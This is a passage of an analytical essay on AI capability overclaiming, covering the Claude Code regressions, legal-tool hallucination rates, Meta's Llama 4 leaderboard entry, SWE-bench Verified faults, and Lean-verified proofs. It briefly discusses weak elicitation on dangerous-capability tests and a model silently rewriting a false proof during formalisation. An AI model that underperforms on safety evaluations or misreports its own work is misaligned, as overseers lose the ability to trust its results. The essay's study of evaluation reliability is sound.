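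Even if Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores for these models were entirely accurate, for a few weeks they overstated the performance some customers could expect, because those customers were no longer getting the system that had produced the scores.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A similar thing happened in March and April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

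| Change | In effect | Checks beforehand | What would plausibly have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Internal tests, which showed slightly worse results and much less waiting | Asking users which they preferred |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, use by staff | Resuming an idle session and continuing for several turns |
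| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing, with no decline on the chosen evaluations | The broader evaluations that Anthropic ran later |

The lower default wasn't a testing failure. The tests correctly predicted the trade-off, and Anthropic misjudged what its customers wanted.

The second change was supposed to make Claude Code delete its old reasoning once, when someone came back to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. The ARC-AGI-3 harness similarly discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, but the Claude Code bug affected paying customers.

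Anthropic had checked this change extensively, so the bug is hard to blame on too little testing overall. The tests missed an unusual situation, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code with the surrounding code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better tools might have caught it, but Opus 4.7 did not launch until three weeks after the bug shipped.

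The short-answer instruction is the best evidence of too little checking. It limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Detecting a drop that small takes a lot of testing. If the drop means three points on a test where a model scores 80%, Anthropic would need to run each version on about 1,400 tasks for the drop to be twice its standard error, although comparing the versions task by task would reduce that number. Anthropic had the resources for this testing, and has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every future change to these instructions.

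After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic had made a related promise to use more sensitive evaluations and run them in more places, but in March 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The earlier faults were in Anthropic's servers and the new ones were in Claude Code's own software, so extra testing of one may have done little to catch faults in the other. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline, so a benchmark run through the API would have produced the usual scores while Claude Code got worse.

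This time customers reacted strongly. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Reputation does put pressure on developers, but it worked slowly here. Anthropic began investigating in early March and fixed the last problem on 20 April.

### Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

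That pressure is weaker on vendors of legal research tools, whose customers may not spot a wrong answer. Two of them also made unusually specific claims. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims on just over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong about the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so on about a third. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%, so the products did reduce the problem.

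Part of the disagreement is about wording. LexisNexis promised that its linked citations would lead to real documents. On the narrowest reading, that claim may have been true, since a false statement can still have a real citation. But a lawyer who buys a "hallucination-free" tool will probably expect more than working links, and by that standard the claim was far too strong.

The vendors could have discovered this with a small test. A tool that hallucinates on 17% of questions has less than a 1% chance of getting through 30 similar questions without a hallucination, so one lawyer could have disproved the broad reading in a few days. Either the vendors didn't run such a test, in which case missing verification is a good explanation for the overclaim, or they ran one and counted only invented citations, in which case the problem was the wording.

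The 2024 rates are too old to describe today's products. In 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools with practising lawyers on legal research questions. The AI systems were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for the lawyers, but they still got roughly one question in five wrong. The comparison didn't include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products that Magesh and colleagues tested, so it gives no new failure rates for them.

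### When an unreliable product proves neither charge

Blaming an unreliable product on overclaiming and underinvestment requires knowing what the developer claimed, how often the product fails under the conditions the claim implies, and which affordable check the developer skipped. The evidence on the legal tools covers the claims and the failure rates. The evidence on Claude Code's short-answer instruction covers the skipped check, but Anthropic's report doesn't connect that instruction to any particular claim about how well the tool would work.

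Complaint counts are a poor substitute for this information. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If each of them asked one question a week and the model failed once in 1,000 times, half a million people would get a bad answer every week. A developer could have done the 3,000 runs without a failure that support such a rate and still receive many complaints.

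Some tasks are hard. In Google DeepMind's own tests, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded on only 36% of its attempts to screw in a light bulb. More testing would have measured that rate more precisely but would not have raised it. How much failures matter also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

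People also find uses that a developer did not expect. OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-4o that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A company can't be expected to test for a use that barely exists, but it has less excuse once the use becomes common, especially if it can see how people use its product.

Finally, the developer may have disclosed the limits. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it explained the change in a message in the product and let users switch back. Most kept the new default, and many were unhappy with the results even though Anthropic had not hidden the trade-off.

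## Other explanations for the same overclaims

At least four other explanations for overclaiming apply even when a developer tests thoroughly. The developer may exaggerate knowingly, the ability may be hard to measure however much the developer spends, the announcement may claim more than the test showed, or journalists and investors may inflate a fair claim. Different announcements may have different causes, and each explanation can be tested against underinvestment.

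| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over underinvestment |
|---|---|
| Knowing exaggeration | Staff knew the published figure was wrong or belonged to another model |
| Difficulty | Expensive, careful tests turn out to be faulty about as often as cheap ones |
| Loose wording | Critics accept the score and dispute only the conclusion |
| Amplification | News coverage makes a stronger claim than the announcement did |

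### Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry

When Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, its press release highlighted Maverick's rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). That put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta got that rating with an "experimental chat version" it had tuned for conversation, and the public could get only the ordinary Maverick.

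Meta did disclose that the 1417 rating belonged to an experimental version of Maverick. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said so in the launch text, which Willison reproduces, but in the same sentence he advertised Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio." The sentence therefore combined one model's rating with another model's cost.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the tuned version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena also added the ordinary Maverick to the leaderboard. It came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

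More testing by Meta would not have prevented this. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", so it knew which model had earned the rating. The Verge also cites a report that Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations, which suggests that Meta already knew of the model's weaknesses from its own tests.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on chat, while another scores 65% and 78%. A table that lists 80% and 78% contains two correct scores, but neither version achieved both, and repeating the tests would only confirm each number.

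Meta's spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants", and The Verge notes that the entry did not explicitly break Arena's rules. Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions. He said users were seeing mixed quality because public implementations were unfinished, as Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready", according to VentureBeat. This is an underinvestment explanation, and it may be right about the mixed quality. But unfinished implementations would have made the released models look worse than they were, and they don't explain why Meta advertised another model's rating.

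LeCun was leaving to launch a startup and had other complaints about Meta, so his remark isn't neutral evidence. It is also unclear whether Meta already had an Arena rating for the ordinary Maverick. The charge that Meta hid this rating is therefore unproven, but its fine print shows that it knowingly advertised the rating of a different model.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) call Llama 4 and FrontierMath warning signals. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The two kept their partnership secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This shows only that OpenAI had an opportunity to cheat. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

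Outside checks helped with Llama 4. Researchers found the substitution by reading Meta's documentation, and Arena showed how much it mattered by rating the model people could download. More verification can therefore limit deliberate exaggeration if someone other than the developer does it.

### Why three reviews per problem were not enough

The second explanation is that measuring AI is hard even for people who spend a lot on it. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI cleaned up in 2024 and retired 18 months later, is a good test of this explanation.

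OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a careful process. The company recruited 93 software developers with Python experience, who had to pass a test based on 50 problems its own engineers had labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and one serious objection was enough to reject a problem. They rejected 68.3%. Even so, OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems the company had kept.

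If every rejected problem was faulty, the reviewers caught about 93% of the faulty problems. The true rate was probably lower, since OpenAI acknowledges that its strict rule also threw out some good problems. The faulty problems the reviewers missed still made up about a sixth of the final set, because the original benchmark had so many.

Whether more money would have solved this depends on why the reviewers missed those faults. If they missed them by chance, three more reviewers per problem would have caught about 93% of the remaining 82, leaving about six, which would support the underinvestment explanation. But if nearly every reviewer overlooks faults of that kind, three more would have missed most of them too.

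There is some evidence for each. The later audit started from problems that o3 kept failing. OpenAI did not announce o3 until the end of 2024, so it could not have had that clue when it built the benchmark, however much it spent. But the reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 software projects. OpenAI gave them time to learn the code, but it could have paid the projects' maintainers, who might have recognised an unfair test more easily.

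Contamination is better evidence of underinvestment. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the benchmark problems, which came from public code. Writing new problems and keeping them private would have reduced this risk but cost much more.

The difficulty explanation also does not easily account for claims that are too strong. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. Both faults make scores too low. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the cleaned-up version. Some of that rise may have come from easier problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty. If developers had published the scores from the original benchmark, they would mostly have underclaimed.

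### The "AGI era" and other undefined claims

The third explanation is that an announcement can pair an accurate score with a conclusion about something the test did not measure. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

Brockman was more cautious elsewhere in the briefing. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

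OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). ARC Prize, a nonprofit, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A near-perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzle games doesn't show that a system meets either definition. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that such a score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's success it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

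OpenAI's definition requires evidence about paid work, and the early evidence was mixed. The Next Web reports that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by about the same margin, on a benchmark weighted by economic value. Neither test covers "most economically valuable work", so these results don't refute Brockman, but they are more relevant to the charter's definition than a puzzle game is.

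More testing can't correct a claim if the speaker hasn't settled what it means. OpenAI and ARC Prize could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about AGI. Benchmarks can have the same problem. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a contested definition or no definition at all.

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) criticises the makers of FrontierMath for writing that its problems "demand deep theoretical understanding, creative insight, and specialized expertise". Fodor accepts that this may be true for people but says it is an open question for language models, especially as the benchmark checks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

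AI has since made mathematical progress that a benchmark score alone could not establish. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Fodor's doubts about AI's mathematical ability now look much weaker, but the criticism of the evidence available at the time still holds. If a claim that goes beyond its test turns out to be true, it was poorly supported but not an overclaim.

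Underinvestment does cause some of this problem. Researchers could verify the claim itself by testing whether models that score well on a "reasoning" benchmark also reason well elsewhere. But such research can correct an announcement only if the announcement defines "reasoning".

### How much exaggeration the press adds

The fourth explanation is that journalists turn reasonable announcements into overclaims. The best-known study of this question, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014), compared 462 press releases on health research from leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories about the findings.

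| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the press release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration themselves, but their stories were three to nine times as likely to contain exaggeration when the press release did. If each press release led to the same number of stories, about 39% of stories would contain exaggerated claims about cause and effect. If the press releases were accurate and journalists kept the same habits, the figure would fall to 18%. The study was observational, so the 18% estimate assumes that the press releases caused the difference. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so that press officers and journalists both do it independently.

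Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with a scientific paper, but an AI launch post is often the main account of the results. A similar study of launch posts would have to compare each post's headline claims with its footnotes, the system card and the news coverage.

Journalists covering Astra repeated one problem and added another. The Next Web mostly passed on a flaw in the announcement when it repeated OpenAI's mismatched comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

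The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* went further than its source. It quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but later described Astra as a system that "reaches human parity on novel problem-solving". Kamradt's claim was about one set of games, while the article's wording could cover almost any new problem.

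Other organisations can also read too much into benchmark scores. Fodor criticises the World Economic Forum for inferring from such scores that language models had exceeded human performance on various cognitive tasks. That conclusion holds only if the benchmark questions represent those tasks well.

Investors matter mainly because they give developers a reason to seek this kind of coverage. The Next Web notes that Brockman's AGI declaration came before OpenAI's planned stock market listing and cites a valuation of $852 billion. Pressure from investors could lead a company to exaggerate, to cut its testing short, or both, as the symptom reading predicts. But amplification after a launch can't explain an overclaim that was already in the launch post.

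### Weak checks also make AI look worse

The direct reading also has to account for underclaims. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers reacting against hype often understated what language systems could do, for example by citing failures of old or weak models as though the best current models had the same limits. Bowman worried that this would damage researchers' credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable AI.

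Repeating the old test on a current model would have corrected many of these claims. Here, too little checking made claims about AI too pessimistic.

A model's score can also be too low because testers did not use the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full ability, a problem called poor elicitation. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. A developer that used only the early harness would have recorded about a tenth of the score the model could reach.

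Critics make a similar complaint about dangerous-capability tests, which developers use to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. When researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

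Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. The higher score measures whether the model succeeds at least once in several attempts, which is easier than succeeding on the first. It may still be the better guide to danger if a user can try repeatedly and recognise a good result.

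These cases show that weak testing can lead developers to greatly underestimate dangerous abilities, the opposite of the usual overclaim. Because the cases were selected, they can't show how often this happens.

### Whether developers look harder for unwelcome errors

The incentive argument's reply is that developers look harder for errors that hurt them than for errors that flatter them. Suppose errors of 10 points are equally likely to raise or lower a score. A developer corrects a share u of the errors that lower its scores and a share v of those that raise them. The average error that remains is

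5 × (u − v) points

If the developer corrects half of the errors that lower its scores and half of those that raise them, or corrects none at all, the average error is zero. If it corrects 80% of the errors that lower its scores but only 20% of those that raise them, its scores will be 3 points too high on average.

More checking can increase overclaiming. If the developer had corrected only 40% of the errors that lowered its scores, the average overclaim would have been 1 point. Correcting 80% of them cuts the proportion of wrong scores from 70% to 50%, but raises the average overclaim to 3 points because most of the remaining errors inflate scores. The effect of underinvestment therefore depends on which checks developers neglect. Hill and Stein found that competition made biologists less careful, but careless work could produce errors in either direction, so their finding doesn't show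 whether underinvestment causes overclaiming.

The review process for SWE-bench Verified fits the asymmetry argument. OpenAI asked reviewers to rate two faults that both made scores too low. Reviewers could mention that a test was too easy to pass, but only in an optional comment.

However, OpenAI had a safety reason for this focus. It was using SWE-bench to judge whether models could act autonomously, and a score that understated their ability could hide a risk. Higher scores were also good publicity, so we can't tell from this example whether OpenAI was motivated by safety, publicity or both.

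A developer's comparisons with rivals can favor its own model without anyone intending it. According to Forlini, companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests themselves. When its own model fails, a developer can inspect the logs and fix the harness, but it has no such logs for a rival's model and little reason to ask for them. Even if everyone copies the figures correctly, the developer will have had more chances to improve its own score.

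Dangerous-capability tests offer a way to check the argument. Developers often welcome a low score on these tests, because a high score can force them to add safeguards or delay a launch. If developers neglect errors that suit them, these scores should tend to be too low, as they were in the cases from Anthropic and Meta.

But developers sometimes act against that interest. Google DeepMind revised its score upward, and OpenAI slowed Astra's release after finding that its hacking ability could reach the company's "Critical" threshold, according to Fried. OpenAI also investigated suspicious successes by its own model in the SWE-bench audit. These examples suggest that developers sometimes look for inconvenient errors, but they don't show that developers look as hard for them as for convenient ones.

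Low scores on dangerous-capability tests could also occur simply because good elicitation takes time and skilled staff. To separate the two explanations, outsiders could apply the same improved elicitation to one model on two tests of similar skills, one that the developer advertises and one that it uses to assess danger. If developers neglect errors that suit them, the score on the danger test should rise more.

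## What happens to claims when checking is compulsory or cheap

The cleanest test of the underinvestment explanation would be to make AI developers check more while leaving them just as eager to impress. Nobody has done this, but medicine and psychology have come fairly close, and mathematics now has a very reliable check that takes little effort.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). From about 2000, researchers had to register these trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and declare a primary outcome, the one measure by which they would judge the treatment. Before that, a team could measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width, then lead with whichever had improved.

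Kaplan and Irvin looked for every randomised trial of a drug or supplement for heart disease between 1970 and 2012 that cost more than $500,000 a year. They found 55. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.0005).

The best evidence about the cause comes from the later group, where 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success. That is about the rate before 2000, as the amplifier reading predicts. Individual measurements in the earlier trials need not have been wrong, because the freedom to pick among them was enough to inflate the results.

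Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were used in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so the later trials were no more likely to test a drug against a working alternative. More precise trials should have found more benefits, not fewer. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve outcomes further, and the NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't be used to separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

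Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether teams registered a trial before publishing its results, not whether they registered it before starting. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, so some teams may have declared their primary outcome when the trial was well under way.

### Planning in advance and being held to the plan

Registration makes researchers plan and lets outsiders compare the plan with the published result. Two reforms in psychology partly separate these effects. In preregistration, researchers post their plan before collecting data, usually without anyone approving it. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan first, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. More than 300 journals offered registered reports by late 2021, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

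Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. Support for that hypothesis was reported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is hard to believe even without the comparison. If half of all hypotheses are true, studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, and 5% of false hypotheses produce a positive result by chance, then 42.5% of results should be positive. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which explains some of the excess but probably not most of it.

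Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They left out registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Positive results made up 69% of results in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Preregistration did seem to improve the studies in other ways. Researchers who preregistered were more likely to have calculated how many participants they needed (55% against 23%), and their median sample was 216 people instead of 116.

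| Comparison | What changed | Positive results, ordinary studies | Positive results, reformed studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered psychology studies | A plan posted in advance | 68% | 69% |
| Registered reports in psychology | A plan, outside review and guaranteed publication | 96% | 44% |
| Large heart trials | A public plan, plus more involvement by the funder | 57% | 8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per paper while Scheel and colleagues counted one. Researchers also choose whether to write a registered report and may do so mainly when they expect a negative result.

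In the 1970s, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* began accepting studies before data collection. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared these registered papers with the journal's other papers over 17 years. About 8.4% of the statistical tests in the registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. If psychic powers don't exist, as most scientists believe, the right answer for honest testing should be roughly 5%, which is close to the registered papers' result.

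So planning alone appears to produce better studies without making results less flattering. Results do become less flattering when someone other than the author approves the plan and can hold the author to it. But a registered report also removes much of the pressure to find something exciting, since publication no longer depends on it, so the symptom reading predicts fewer overclaims there too. The heart trials are better evidence because their researchers presumably still wanted successes, yet positive reports fell.

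An AI company that writes an internal test plan before a launch is like a psychologist who preregisters a study. It may run a better test, but nothing stops it from setting the plan aside if the scores are disappointing.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

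The claim had grown in steps. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a modest post, after which the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Weil then described them as "previously unsolved".

Nobody disputed the solutions. The missing check was a message to Bloom asking what "open" meant. That would have taken almost no effort, so the incentive argument explains this case poorly, and haste and enthusiasm explain it better. Bloom thought finding forgotten papers was impressive enough without exaggeration, since it is useful to mathematicians.

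### What the proof checker Lean settles

By 2026, AI companies could support a mathematical claim with much stronger evidence by writing the theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean rejects a proof with a gap unless the author has marked the gap with an explicit placeholder or added an assumption to cover it, and other people can search for both.

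OpenAI used Lean to verify its September 2026 proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean and verify it. OpenAI presented the result on a press call. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with two rival mathematicians who had published Lean versions of their work. Once OpenAI's own Lean code was public, anyone could confirm the theorem without trusting the company.

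You and colleagues, whose model of peer review appeared earlier, explain why this kind of check is so valuable. They define the effective cost of verification as

c/κ

where c is the price of the check and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how decisively it settles the question. A $10,000 check that settles a question completely has an effective cost of $10,000. A $1,000 benchmark run with a κ of 0.05 has an effective cost of $20,000, although it looks ten times cheaper. Careful proofs have always had a κ close to 1, but experts could need months to read them. AI-written Lean proofs keep κ high and greatly reduce c.

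But Lean settles only whether the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. That leaves at least four other questions.

**Does the formal statement match the problem?** In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes an inequality that an AI tool translated into Lean and another AI system, AlphaProof, quickly proved. But the translation used whole-number division, which rounds 3/2 down to 1, so n^(3/2) became n. For n = 100, this gives 100 instead of 1,000. Tao looked over the statement and missed the error because it "looked" right. He expected later steps of the project to expose such a mistake, but no later step would expose one in the final theorem. In a separate post, Tao warned about Lean proofs that add their own axioms or tamper with the checking.

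*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is supposed to formalize. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the written one was still wrong.

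Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in Lean. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

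Lean does not check whether a result is new. It would accept a proof copied from a 50-year-old journal, so it could have verified all ten Erdős solutions without exposing the overclaim.

The rival mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to them. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. Only training records and correspondence could settle who deserves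 the credit.

Easy checking therefore almost completely closed one part of the measurement gap, but not the wording gap. It also works only for claims that come with a way to check them. In February 2026, as mathematicians prepared to publish their solutions to a set of ten challenge problems, Tao still expected many AI-generated proofs, "both trustworthy and dubious".

Benchmark designers can use the same method. Epoch AI has built a test on open conjectures that accepts only a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. This nearly eliminates lenient grading, if the formal statements are correct. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it gets no credit, so any remaining grading errors should mostly produce underclaims. No comparable check exists for a claim that an assistant books flights reliably, because nobody can formally specify every airline website.

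### When the law requires evidence first

Advertisers in the United States already have a duty to check: they need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) developed this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn product and restated it in a 1983 policy statement. A company that writes "tests prove" in an advertisement implies that such tests exist. A claim without adequate support breaks the rule even if it later turns out to be true.

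The FTC decides how much evidence a claim needs by weighing the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts would consider reasonable. This test is close to the standard for underinvestment used earlier, because the FTC counts harm to customers in full.

Two cases that ended in 2025 apply the rule to AI. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the work of a human lawyer or retained lawyers to assess its quality. The final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The lack of testing was itself the violation, so the FTC didn't have to measure how often the service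 was wrong.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that its model had been trained to classify only academic text, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material. The 98% figure may have been more accurate for academic papers, which would make this mostly a use gap.

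Workado could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by testing its detector on 20 texts. A detector that is right 53% of the time has less than a 0.01% chance of classifying at least 19 of them correctly. This is the best legal example of the direct reading. However, both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and either company may have suspected the truth and chosen not to check.

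The cases also show the limits of a legal duty. The rule was decades old when both companies made their claims, and it did not stop them. The FTC acts after the fact and in few cases, and DoNotPay's order covered people who had subscribed as early as 2021. Neither case concerned a leading developer's launch post. The rule also doesn't cover "puffery", meaning boasts so vague that customers aren't expected to rely on them. "98% accurate" needs evidence, but "the world's most intelligent model" might not, so strict enforcement could lead companies to replace false numbers with vague superlatives.

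### Which remedy closes which gap

Developers and benchmark owners could adopt several checks without waiting for a regulator.

| Remedy | What it would correct | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's owner runs the test | Mismatched harnesses and unreproducible scores | Faulty questions, loose wording |
| An audit trail accompanies the score | Broken or leaked questions | How many results the developer tried |
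| The test uses fresh, private questions | Contamination and lucky winners | Faults that outsiders can't see |
| The developer discloses every variant it ran | Selective reporting | Dishonest counts, performance in real use |

**Tests run by the owner.** ARC Prize labels the scores it produces itself "ARC Prize Verified". Because it controls the conditions, it could run Astra in two harnesses and show how much the harness affected the score. Even the cheapest of those runs cost more than $17,000 at list prices. If developers pay, the owner comes to depend on the companies it grades. ARC Prize publishes both scores, which answers developers' objection that the owner's harness may not resemble their product.

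Running the test centrally still does not stop companies from selecting their best results. Arena collected all the votes on its own leaderboard, but Meta could still enter 27 private versions before a launch. A leaderboard's owner has to publish how many versions each company tested as well as how the best one did.

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the owner did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra would apply this to companies' internal tests too. Outsiders can't check the internal coding evaluation in Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7, which compared the model only with Anthropic's previous one, or the scores on Cursor's own CursorBench that Cursor used to promote its Composer 2.5 model.

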